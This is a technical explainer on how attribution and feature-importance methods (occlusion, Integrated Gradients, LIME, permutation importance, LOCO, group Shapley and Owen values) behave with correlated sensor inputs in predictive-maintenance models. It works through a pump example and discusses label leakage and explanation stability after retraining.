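The bar chart beside an alert can show Shapley values or the results of occlusion, Integrated Gradients or LIME, all of which explain a single prediction. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) instead measure how much an input matters to accuracy over a whole fleet, but their results look much the same on a chart.

The examples below use model A, $2x_1+x_3$, and the alerted pump, whose bearing vibration, casing vibration and load are 2, 2 and 1. For the fleet-wide methods, the examples also assume that the true target is $2x_1+x_3$, so model A makes no errors.

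### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one reading with a reference value, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. With the fleet average of 0 as the reference, replacing bearing vibration lowers model A's score from 5 to 1. Replacing casing vibration changes nothing, and replacing load lowers the score to 4. The attributions are therefore (4, 0, 1), the same as the marginal Shapley values.

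The two methods agree here because model A adds up its inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion calculates only one term of the Shapley average, the one in which the input is added last. Occlusion can therefore miss the contributions of redundant sensors. Suppose a model scores a pump by the larger of its two vibration readings, and both are 2. Replacing either reading leaves the other at 2, so the score doesn't change and occlusion gives both sensors zero. The Shapley values with the same reference are 1 and 1.

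Occlusion also creates off-manifold inputs, such as a pump with a casing vibration of 2 and a bearing vibration of 0. A variant called Prediction Difference Analysis draws the replacement from values that are likely given the other readings. The average replacement for the bearing reading is then 1.8, model A's score falls only to 4.6, and the attributions become (0.4, 0, 1). Load now ranks above bearing vibration, because the 0.4 measures only what the bearing reading adds once the casing reading is known.

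### Integrated Gradients

A gradient gives the slope of the score for each input, which is how fast the score changes when that input rises and the others stay fixed. The slope at the case can be misleading. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the score is $1-e^{-5x}$ and the case is $x=1$. The score rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but it levels off, so the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

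Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, and the software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. It multiplies each input's average slope by the distance that input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. Software usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's score. The method needs a model with usable slopes, which rules out tree models such as XGBoost, whose scores change in jumps. Model A's slopes are 2, 0 and 1 everywhere, so a baseline of zero gives attributions of (4, 0, 1).

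On this pump, both vibrations rise together along the path, and every point on the path resembles a real pump. Model C, which adds 10 points when bearing vibration exceeds casing vibration by more than 1.5, therefore also gets attributions of (4, 0, 1). Its marginal Shapley values were about (7.5, −3.5, 1).

Other paths do pass through combinations of inputs that don't occur in the data. For example, the cooling valve opens when oil temperature passes 60 °C. If the baseline is 20 °C with the valve shut and the case is 60 °C with the valve fully open, the halfway point is 40 °C with the valve half open, which the controller never produces. A baseline of all zeros can cause the same problem if the sensors on a real machine never all read zero at once.

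Even along a plausible path, the slopes may not be meaningful. Each slope describes what happens when one vibration changes and the other stays fixed, and the training data contain few examples of this. The model $3x_1-x_2+x_3$ also gives the alerted pump a score of 5, and across the fleet its scores differ from model A's with a standard deviation of only 0.45. Its Integrated Gradients attributions are (6, −2, 1), and a reader could conclude from the −2 that casing vibration is a good sign.

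### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients. For model A, these coefficients are the slopes (2, 0, 1). Multiplying each slope by its reading's distance from average gives (4, 0, 1) again.

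It might seem safer to make the copies resemble real pumps, with the two vibrations correlated. But then hardly any copies show one vibration high and the other low, and the fit can't easily tell which of them moved the score. The variance of each vibration's coefficient grows by the variance inflation factor:

$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, and at 0.99 it is 50. This doesn't affect model A, because a linear formula fits it perfectly. A curved model's scores deviate from the fitted line, and these deviations act as noise. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 1, and LIME uses 100 equally weighted copies with each vibration spread by one standard deviation. Each vibration's coefficient then has a standard error of 0.10 if the copies are independent and 0.23 if they are correlated at 0.9.

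With correlated copies, the errors in the two coefficients also tend to have opposite signs. Refitting with new copies shifts weight from one vibration coefficient to the other, while their sum, with a standard error of 0.10, stays fairly steady. The fit shows how much vibration matters overall, but not how much each sensor contributes.

LIME usually alters each input independently, which avoids the inflation but can produce off-manifold inputs, especially when the alterations are large. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies of the alerted pump all look realistic, and model C gets the same coefficients as model A. With a standard deviation of 1, about 14% of the copies trigger model C's 10-point rule, and its coefficients become about (3.6, −1.6, 1) if all copies are weighted equally. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) counts LIME among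 the methods that avoid extrapolation because it evaluates the model near real data. However, LIME avoids extrapolation only when the alterations are small compared with the usual differences between related sensors.

Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, compared LIME with SHAP on simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. They trained several models to predict how many flights each engine had left, then explained the predictions for ten engines. In the example they plotted, LIME's attributions for one measurement were steady early and late in the engine's decline but fluctuated in between. SHAP's attributions changed more smoothly, and SHAP generally gave more similar explanations for similar engine readings than LIME did.

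The fluctuations are a reason to distrust a single LIME chart, but they don't show that SHAP was right. The researchers had no correct attribution to compare with, and a chart that never changed would have had a perfect stability score even if it was wrong. They also didn't test whether correlation caused the fluctuations. For a reviewer, the more useful finding is that one method's explanations of XGBoost and random forest models agreed more closely than SHAP and LIME explanations of a single model.

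### Attention weights

Some neural networks that read sensor histories represent each moment as a list of numbers and combine these lists in a weighted average. Users often interpret the weights, called attention weights, as attributions that show how important each moment was.

If each moment's list mixes data from all the sensors, its weight applies to all of them, so a weight of 0.6 on the eighth minute multiplies the contributions of bearing vibration, casing vibration and load by 0.6. The weight may draw attention to the eighth minute, but readers can't use it to tell which sensor mattered.

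A network can instead give each sensor its own weight, but correlated sensors make those weights ambiguous. If both vibration sensors read 2, the weighted average is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Sarpong and Commey describe research that found, more generally, that different attention patterns can lead to identical or nearly identical predictions. An engineer who wants to name a sensor would do better to apply occlusion or Integrated Gradients to the network's sensor inputs.

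### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error on a set of test cases rises when the software shuffles one input among the cases, for example by giving each pump another pump's bearing reading. The software doesn't retrain the model.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model predicts perfectly, shuffling an input raises the squared error by the average squared change in the prediction. Shuffling bearing vibration changes model A's score by twice the difference between two unrelated readings. That difference has a variance of 2, so the error rises by 4 × 2 = 8. It rises by 0 for casing vibration and by 2 for load.

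These figures describe the model's performance on the whole fleet, so they can be wrong for any one alert. A pump with readings of (0, 0, 5) also scores 5. Integrated Gradients attributes all 5 points to load, but permutation importance still ranks bearing vibration first.

Hooker and colleagues mainly argue that shuffling a correlated input creates off-manifold inputs, which force the model to extrapolate beyond its training data. This is harmless for a linear model, because the rise in error is $2\beta^2$ times the input's variance whatever the correlation, but not for flexible models. The researchers trained 100 random forests on correlated inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an outcome that depended only on $x_1$ and noise. A random forest averages the outcomes of similar training cases. It has no similar cases where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so some trees rely on cases that match on $x_1$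 and others on cases that match on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changes the predictions and makes $x_2$ look more important than it is. Neural networks trained on the same data instead gave predictions that varied much more from one network to the next in regions without data.

The effect can be large. Model C's 10-point rule affects almost no real pumps, but shuffling either vibration reading triggers it on about 14% of rows. Shuffling raises model C's squared error by about 35 for bearing vibration, 14 for casing vibration and 2 for load, compared with 8, 0 and 2 for model A.

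Hooker and colleagues recommend several replacements. One is conditional permutation, which draws new values that are likely given the other inputs. Another, LOCO, drops the input and retrains the model. A third shuffles the input and then retrains, which keeps the number of inputs the same and makes comparison with the original model statistically fairer. In their simulations with random forests, neural networks and linear models, the replacements ranked the inputs in broadly the same order.

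They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. Extrapolation may explain part of this difference, but retraining also lowers the rank of any input that others can replace, and temperature is correlated with the time of year. The choice of method therefore matters in practice, but this example doesn't show how much of the original ranking was an error.

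Conditional permutation requires a way to generate plausible values. A common technique predicts the input from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, but Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can produce impossible values. They instead use ranks to convert each input to a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back to the original scale. If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between inputs, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. In the pump example, the predicted bearing vibration is 0.9 times the casing vibration, and the errors have a variance of 0.19. Shuffling them raises model A's squared error by 4 × 2 × 0.19 = 1.52. Shuffling load still raises it by 2, so load now ranks first.

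### LOCO and the reversed ranking

LOCO removes an input, trains a new model without it and compares the two models' errors. Without bearing vibration, the best available model is $1.8x_2+x_3$, because the expected bearing vibration is 0.9 times the casing vibration. Its squared error is 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76. Removing casing vibration doesn't increase the error, and removing load increases it by 1.

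| Input | Rise in squared error when shuffled | Rise when removed, with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing vibration | 8 | 0.76 |
| Casing vibration | 0 | 0 |
| Load | 2 | 1 |

Bearing vibration is four times as important as load by permutation importance, but less important than load by LOCO. In this example, the order reverses whenever the correlation between the two vibrations is above about 0.87. Permutation importance measures how much the existing model relies on a reading. It is the better guide to the effect of a sensor failing in service, because nobody retrains the model when that happens. LOCO measures how much worse a new model would perform without the sensor, which matters when deciding which sensors to buy or remove.

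LOCO doesn't query the model that raised the alert, so its results would be the same if the plant were running model B, which uses the casing sensor and ignores the bearing sensor. Permutation importance, however, would change to 0 for bearing vibration, 7.2 for casing vibration and 2 for load.

Researchers disagree about whether an importance measure should discount redundant inputs. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that an input should get zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs. They criticise fleet-wide Shapley measures for breaking this rule by crediting inputs only because they are correlated with a useful one. They accept that the discount isn't always desirable. A house's floor area and number of rooms overlap, for example, but both are useful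 for predicting its price.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, agree that LOCO and conditional permutation suit decisions about which inputs to select or acquire. They propose dividing the shared part among the inputs when the aim is to explain how a signal reaches a model through several related measurements. Their method converts the inputs into independent components, measures the importance of each component and assigns it back to the original inputs. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, the method reduces to a known formula. This gives the pump's inputs 2.38, 1.62 and 1, which add up to 5, the variance of the true quantity. Casing vibration gets 1.62 because it carries much of the same signal, although removing it would not make the predictions worse.

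The discount is right for a decision to remove one sensor, but it becomes dangerous when someone removes several at once. Removing both vibration sensors raises the squared error by 4, although their separate LOCO results add up to only 0.76. If the plant had an exact duplicate of the bearing sensor, LOCO would give zero to every vibration sensor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume there are no such duplicates and suggest filtering them out first. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and then retraining.

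### Choosing by question and cost

The first three methods in the table explain one prediction, and the others describe performance across many cases.

| Method | Question answered | Behaviour under correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does this score fall if one reading returns to a reference value? | Redundant inputs can hide each other; many queries are off-manifold | One model call per input, plus one |
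| Integrated Gradients | How much did each input add on the way from the baseline to this case? | The path may leave the data; slopes for related inputs may be arbitrary | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| LIME | Which linear formula best matches the model near this case? | Correlated copies make coefficients unstable; independent copies can be off-manifold | One model call per altered copy |
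| Permutation importance | How much does the existing model's accuracy depend on this input? | Flexible models extrapolate, which can inflate the importance of related inputs | One pass through the test data per input and shuffle |
| Conditional permutation | How much does the existing model's accuracy depend on what only this input provides? | Shared information gets little credit | As for permutation, plus a model of each input given the others |
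| LOCO | How much accuracy would a new model lose without this input? | Shared information gets little credit; exact duplicates get zero | One retrained model per input |

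## Finding dependent inputs and explaining them as groups

Most of the disagreement in the pump example is about how to divide credit between two sensors that measure nearly the same thing. An analyst can avoid dividing it by assigning the pair one joint contribution. This requires knowing which inputs belong together, and the search should start with documentation because engineers create some of the dependence on purpose.

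### Computed inputs and leaked labels

For each input, the analyst should record which sensor it comes from, what formula produces it and what period it covers. The analyst can then see that hydraulic power is calculated from flow and pressure, and a ten-minute average from its raw signal. The list should also include the label, which is the outcome the model learned to predict, because a label can share a formula with an input.

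This happened in a dairy. Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, monitored a rotary valve in an Irish pilot plant with a three-axis accelerometer. Their inputs included the vibration along each axis and the combined magnitude:

$$r_{\text{mag}}=\sqrt{r_x^2+r_y^2+r_z^2}$$

There was no accepted criterion for a worn valve, so the researchers labelled a record anomalous if $r_{\text{mag}}$ was 0.5 mm/s or less and normal otherwise. They also kept $r_{\text{mag}}$ as an input. Their preferred model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, classified all 258 test records correctly. Its explanation ranked $r_{\text{mag}}$ first, and the curve for $r_{\text{mag}}$ changed sign near 0.5.

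The explanation is accurate, but it only recovers the rule that the researchers wrote. The accuracy and the attribution would be just as good for a valve that never wore out. Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge that the label explains the perfect score, and that they studied one valve without measuring its wear. The label may not match what an engineer would call abnormal. It marks the quietest 45% of records as anomalous, while a clustering method that didn't use the labels picked out 25 of the most violent. The plant used condition information from the system to support its decision to keep the valve in service a few months past its annual replacement, and a reader could mistake the 100% accuracy for evidence for that decision.

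Removing $r_{\text{mag}}$ from the inputs wouldn't fix the problem, because the label is equivalent to $r_x^2+r_y^2+r_z^2\le0.25$, which a model that adds up curves can reproduce exactly from the other three inputs. The better remedy is a label from another source, such as an inspection of the removed valve.

A label can also leak through an input that is known only after the outcome. *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public dataset of 10,000 simulated milling-machine records. One column states whether the machine failed, and five others state the type of fault. The column for heat-dissipation faults appears among the inputs in the SHAP chart, with a strong positive contribution, and the researchers take this as evidence that thermal management matters. But a live system couldn't use this column to predict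 a failure, because nobody knows the type of a failure before it happens.

It is also unclear whether the SHAP chart explains a prediction of failure at all. The model that Zhao and colleagues selected has a published mean squared error of 0.896 and explains 77.4% of the variance, so the variance of its target must be about 0.896 / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 4. A label that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so these figures must belong to some other target.

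Two checks catch many leaks. First, the analyst asks whether each value would exist at the moment of the alert. Second, the analyst tries to predict the label from each input alone, using a single threshold. If one input predicts the label almost perfectly, the analyst should ask whoever created the label how they did it.

### What pairwise correlation misses

The usual next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of inputs. In the milling data, air temperature and process temperature correlate at 0.88, and speed and torque at −0.88, because at constant power the torque falls as the speed rises. Both pairs are strongly dependent, so the analyst should group inputs by the size of the correlation and ignore its sign. Zhao and colleagues name process temperature as the most influential input, but it is so closely correlated with air temperature that the analyst can't tell from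 the ranking whether the machine was overheating or the workshop was warm.

Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss curved relationships. If a shaft vibrates more when it shifts either left or right, its position and vibration can have zero correlation even though position determines vibration. Du and colleagues use a similar pair, a symmetrically distributed quantity and its square, to show how LOCO can mislead. LOCO assigns the square zero importance because the original quantity determines it. If the outcome depends only on the square, LOCO assigns both inputs zero importance.

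Other measures detect such curves. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses the maximal information coefficient, which is based on how much one input reduces uncertainty about another. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups the variables in time series with another nonlinear measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. On four datasets, deleting the parts that the explanations ranked highest hurt the model more with these groups than with groups based on ordinary correlation or chance. This supports using nonlinear measures to describe a model, but it doesn't test whether the groups correspond to parts of a machine.

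Delays can hide dependence too. Suppose load rises and falls smoothly every 80 minutes and oil temperature follows the same pattern 20 minutes later. The correlation between simultaneous readings is zero, but it becomes 1 when the analyst shifts one series by 20 minutes. Calculating correlations at several delays can reveal such dependence. Trying many delays will also turn up some strong correlations by chance, so the analyst needs to check any important ones on data from a different period.

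Some dependence involves more than two inputs. If a meter records the total of ten independent, equally variable flows, the total's correlation with each flow is only 0.32, even though the ten flows together determine it exactly. To detect such dependence, the analyst can predict each input from all the others. The more of an input's variance the prediction explains, the more redundant the input is.

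All these measurements can change as equipment ages. In the dairy, Mhapsekar and colleagues found that the correlations between the three axes weakened the longer the valve was in service, although different operating conditions might also explain this. Groups based only on new equipment may not suit worn equipment. Analysts should therefore measure dependence separately for each operating state and, where records allow, for machines with known faults.

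### Clusters and the plant diagram

Hierarchical clustering groups inputs by how strongly they depend on each other. It defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the strength of their dependence, joins the closest pair, and repeats until all the inputs are in one tree. On the pump, the two vibrations are 0.1 apart and load is 1 away from both, so cutting the tree at any distance between 0.1 and 1 gives a vibration group and a load group. Real data rarely have such an obvious cut. Miroshnikov and colleagues keep the whole tree, so a user can see how the explanation changes as the groups become broader.

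The analyst should then compare the clusters with the plant diagram, which shows how the equipment connects. If a cluster contains sensors from machines with no physical connection, their readings may all be affected by the weather, a production schedule or the same data processing step. If two sensors on the same shaft fall into different clusters, one of them may be dead, mislabeled or have a clock that runs late. These problems are easier to fix before anyone interprets an attribution.

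### One contribution per group

Dividing credit among many related sensors can hide their combined contribution. If a model spread its weight evenly over ten vibration sensors, all reading 2, each would get 0.4 of the 4 points. Load, with 1 point, would move to the top of the chart.

Group attribution avoids this by revealing or hiding all the members of a group together. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to $k$ groups instead of $d$ inputs:

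$$\phi_{G_i}=\sum_{T\subseteq K\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(G_T\cup G_i)-v(G_T)\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the list of groups, $T$ is a set of groups that leaves out group $i$, and $G_T$ contains all the inputs in the groups in $T$. The usual axioms still hold, but they apply to groups rather than individual inputs. Grouping also greatly reduces the computation, because six groups require only 64 values of $v$, however many sensors they contain.

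For the alerted pump with readings of (2, 2, 1), $v$ is 0 with nothing known, 4 with both vibrations known, 1 with load known and 5 with everything known. The vibration group adds 4 whether it comes before or after load, so it gets 4 and load gets 1 for both models and both value functions.

This agreement depends on several properties of the example. The marginal and conditional versions agree because load is independent of the vibrations, so neither group helps to predict the other. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for any model when the groups are independent. The order doesn't matter because both models add load to a vibration term. Models A and B agree because this pump's two vibrations are equal. If the readings were (2, 1, 1), the models' scores would be 5 and 3, so model A would give the vibration group 4 and model B would give it 2.

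Grouping still makes the two models much easier to compare. Across the fleet, the difference between their marginal values for bearing vibration has a standard deviation of 2, but the difference between their values for the vibration group has a standard deviation of only 0.89. The difference between their scores has the same standard deviation, 0.89, so the grouped explanations differ no more than the predictions do. This helps when a plant retrains its model and the ranking of single sensors flips.

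Group attribution also avoids some off-manifold inputs. When the software treats the vibration readings as missing, it takes both from the same background pump, so it never combines a shaking bearing with a quiet casing from another pump. Model C's misleading values of 7.5 and −3.5 become a single contribution of 4. Combinations of readings from different groups can still be unrealistic, which is another reason to make the groups as independent as possible.

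### Adding up an existing chart

Jullum and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of a group's members add up to the group's own Shapley value if the groups are independent and the model adds up separate terms for each group. For marginal Shapley values, the second condition is enough. When these conditions fail, the sum can differ from the group's value.

Suppose a score is 1 if a pump is running, its outlet valve is closed and its relief valve is stuck, and 0 otherwise. In the reference case, none of these conditions holds. Each condition has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two valve conditions add up to 2/3. But if the valve conditions form one group, the group and the pump condition each get 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other.

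Dependence between groups has a similar effect. When the site recorded casing vibration on two identical channels, each channel had a conditional value of 1.2 under model A, for a sum of 2.4. As one group, the channels have a value of 1.8, the same as the original casing sensor. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it isn't a proper Shapley value for the group and takes longer to calculate. Someone who has only the finished chart can still use the sum as an approximation, provided they label it as one.

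Group scores that average absolute SHAP values need more caution. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting inputs in medical models, scores each group by the average absolute SHAP value of its members. For model A, the average absolute values across the fleet are 1.6 for bearing vibration, 0 for casing vibration and 0.8 for load. The vibration group therefore scores 0.8, the same as load. Adding a second unused casing channel would lower the group's score to 0.53. Such a score may help decide which groups to keep in a model, but a mechanic shouldn't read it as the group's contribution to an alert.

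### Dividing credit inside a group

The Owen value gives each group a total and then divides it among the members. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes this as two games, one between the groups and one inside each group, both solved with the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, in which an input's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) emphasises that the Owen value still gives each member a number, unlike merging the members into a single player.

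The duplicate casing channels show how this can help. These are the conditional values for model A:

| Method | Bearing | Casing channel 1 | Casing channel 2 | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Owen value, casing channels grouped | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Owen value, all vibration sensors grouped | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

Grouping the two channels restores the bearing's original value of 2.2, so a second cable no longer changes the ranking. Grouping all three vibration sensors doesn't restore it, because the duplicated signal still counts twice inside the group. The analyst would need a casing subgroup inside the vibration group, and Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the method to such nested groups.

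The Owen value doesn't settle whether to blame the bearing or the casing. With one casing channel and a vibration group, model A's marginal Owen values are still (4, 0, 1), and its conditional ones are still (2.2, 1.8, 1). The group total is 4 in both cases, but the split between bearing and casing still depends on the value function.

### Groups that someone can inspect

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs either by type or by dependence, and say there is no gold standard. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also allows groups that follow the structure of the model, such as its input channels. *Shapley Sets* instead groups inputs that interact in the model. It would leave the pump's two vibration sensors separate, because they don't interact in model A or model B.

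For a physical intervention, the most useful group is one that somebody can inspect or repair as a unit. All the sensors on one bearing housing make a good group, because a mechanic who opens the housing can check everything they measure. Statistical clusters don't always match these groups. Motor current and oil temperature may form a cluster because both rise with load, but an electrician would check one and a lubrication technician the other. It makes sense to put the two inputs in separate groups and note in the explanation that load affects both.

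When grouping inputs by dependence conflicts with grouping them by repair boundaries, the analyst can calculate the explanation both ways. If the cooling system ranks first under both groupings, the choice between them hardly matters. If the top-ranked group changes, the attribution doesn't justify sending one technician rather than another, and a cheap test that distinguishes the two faults is more useful than further calculation.

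A chart of grouped inputs can't show which member of a group matters. Suppose a model scores pumps by $x_1+x_2+x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the vibration group. Readings of (2, 2, 1) and (4, 0, 1) both give that group 4 points. In the first pump the two sensors agree, but in the second they differ by 4, about nine times the standard deviation of their usual difference. The second pump may have a faulty sensor or a broken mounting, but its vibration bar looks the same as the first pump's. Contributions of 6 and −6 within a group would cancel and leave no bar. The display should therefore list the members' readings beside the bar and flag members that disagree more than usual.

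### Removing or separating the overlap

Instead of grouping related inputs, an analyst can drop some of them, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest for exact duplicates. In the dairy data, peak acceleration along one axis has a 0.93 correlation with peak acceleration along another, so it is a candidate for removal. Mhapsekar and colleagues kept it in their model and point out that only a controlled experiment could show the effect of removing it.

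Dropping an input simplifies the chart by limiting what it can show. Without the bearing sensor, the retrained model $1.8x_2+x_3$ would attribute 3.6 points to casing vibration, and the bearing wouldn't appear on the chart even if it was the part that had worn. The plant would also lose the comparison between the two sensors, which can reveal a broken mounting.

Residualising keeps both inputs but replaces one with the part that the other can't predict. For the alerted pump, the expected casing vibration is 1.8, so the casing reading of 2 becomes a residual of 0.2. Model B then gives bearing vibration 3.6 points and the casing residual 0.4. If the analyst residualises bearing vibration instead, model B gives casing vibration all 4 points. The shared credit goes to whichever input is left unchanged, so the analyst needs a physical reason for choosing which one to residualise.

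Suppose oil temperature is the sum of load and hidden wear, which vary independently and by the same amount. Temperature alone explains half the variation in wear, but temperature minus load explains all of it. An engineer who knows that load heats the oil can build a much better input by subtracting load's expected effect from the temperature. On real equipment, the engineer has to estimate that effect, and a formula based on healthy machines may be wrong for faulty ones.

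Disentangled Feature Importance, the method of Du and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to name the driving input, but the user must choose how to construct the independent components, and the scores depend on that choice. For two identical vibration sensors and model A's formula, one construction that Du and colleagues use gives each sensor a score of 4, and the scores of the three inputs add up to 9, although the variance to be explained is only 5. Their formula for normally distributed inputs gives each sensor a score of 2 as the correlation approaches 1.

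Du and colleagues report stable results in simulations and in an analysis of HIV resistance to antibodies, but they warn against treating a high score as proof that an input is indispensable. The scores also describe a whole population, so they can't explain a single alert.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) addresses the opposite need, finding inputs that a new model could do without. It calculates how much an input improves predictions in each order of adding the inputs, and takes the smallest improvement instead of the average. Suppose the true target is $2x_1+x_3$. Bearing vibration reduces the squared error by 4 if it is added before casing vibration and by 0.76 if it is added after, so it scores 0.76. Casing vibration reduces the error by 3.24 or 0, so it scores 0. Load scores 1. LOCO gives the same scores.

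MinShap may select inputs more consistently than LOCO when data are limited. On four simulated problems with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases, Zheng and Raskutti repeated the selection 100 times and measured how much the selected sets overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The average overlap was between 0.78 and 0.98 for MinShap and between 0.67 and 0.74 for LOCO. When they ran LOCO on many subsamples and kept the inputs it selected most often, its overlap rose to between 0.72 and 1.00. MinShap's remaining advantage was mainly its shorter running time.

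For MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti also assume that the outcome doesn't cause any of the inputs. Equipment can easily violate this assumption, since a worn bearing causes the vibration that the sensors record. Predicting a later failure doesn't solve this if hidden wear affects both the present readings and the failure. In the oil-temperature example, load alone doesn't help predict wear, so its smallest improvement is zero and MinShap would discard it. Yet once temperature is known, load explains the other half of the variation. Before removing a sensor that MinShap marks as redundant, an engineer should retrain the model without it and check that its predictions are still as good.

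## Checking whether the explanation survives retraining

After the plant retrains its model, the attribution chart may support opening a different part. For example, models A and B both give the alerted pump a score of 5, but the marginal attributions for bearing vibration, casing vibration and load are (4, 0, 1) under model A and (0, 4, 1) under model B. If retraining can turn one model into the other, neither chart is a good reason to choose between the bearing and the casing mounts.

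### Equal accuracy, opposite rankings

Accuracy doesn't always determine which model to keep. Suppose the true risk is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, so that both vibrations matter equally. Model A's error is the difference between the two vibrations, and model B's error is the same difference with the opposite sign. Each has a mean squared error of 0.2, while the risk has a variance of 4.8. A different random seed or a few extra records can then change which model training produces.

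The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Attributions have the Rashomon property if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first input has the larger attribution and another in which the second does.

When inputs are correlated, explanations of boosted-tree models such as XGBoost are prone to changing after retraining. Boosting builds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that whichever correlated input the first trees happen to use keeps an advantage in the later ones. They simulated five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9. In a single model, the top input's share of the attribution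 grew as they added trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions, the share stayed flat.

A bigger boosted model therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, the rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for one model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the usual practice of keeping the best single model, and about 0.977 for averages over independent models. These figures look close because rank correlation changes little when two inputs swap places. With 20 inputs, swapping the top two lowers it only from 1 to 0.998, even though the mechanic would open a different part. Seed agreement has the same weakness because it is this correlation measured between models that differ only in their random seed.

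Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. Jakubowski and colleagues trained five turbofan models, all with typical errors between 14.8 and 15.4 flights. For one engine measurement, the SHAP values levelled off near failure in three of the models but kept falling in a neural network.

### Four reasons a chart can change

If an engineer reruns an explanation and gets a different chart, the cause could be sampling error, the background data, the training seed or the training data, and each has a different remedy.

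Sampling error arises because most software estimates Shapley values from a random selection of orders or subsets of the inputs. In *To Trust or Not*, a 2023 prognostics conference paper, Cohen, Byon and Huan measured this error for a neural network that predicts the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines from 129 inputs. They repeated each explanation 30 times. The standard deviation of the summed attributions fell from 5.39 flight cycles with 10 samples to 1.79 with 100, while the running time for the 30 repetitions rose from about 3 minutes to 30. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

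Cohen and colleagues put an interval around the sum of the Shapley values and also plot an approximate 95% interval for each input. The interval around the sum is less useful, because exact Shapley values add up to a difference between two predictions that anyone can calculate directly, and errors in two bars can cancel in the sum. The intervals for individual inputs help to show whether more sampling could change the order of the bars. Neither kind of interval allows for retraining, because Cohen and colleagues explained one fixed model throughout.

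Using a random sample of reference cases as background data adds noise to the explanation. With 100 background pumps, the average bearing vibration has a standard error of 0.1, so model A's bar for bearing vibration varies around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. That is too little to bring it below the bar for load, at 1, but it could reorder two bars of similar length. Choosing a different population, such as healthy pumps only, changes what the pump is compared with, so the resulting differences in the bars aren't noise.

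Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept trained models fixed and drew five background samples of 100 rows each. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, the top input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A common measure of the distance between attributions barely changed, because small shifts were enough to reorder inputs with similar attributions. The software's sampling of subsets, which the researchers couldn't fully control, may have contributed to the differences. Summarising the background data by cluster averages made the runs agree much better, but runs that agree can still estimate the intended attributions poorly. The top three inputs differed from those obtained with the full background data by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

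The training seed controls random steps such as which rows each tree uses. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that XGBoost ranked the inputs identically for all 50 seeds with its random selection of rows and columns turned off. Such a pipeline looks stable until it is retrained on different data. On breast cancer data with 30 inputs, which form 435 pairs, they called a pair unstable if its two inputs swapped order more than 10% of the time. Changing only the seed, with random row selection on, made 67 pairs unstable. Changing only which 80% of the rows the model was trained on made 45 unstable.

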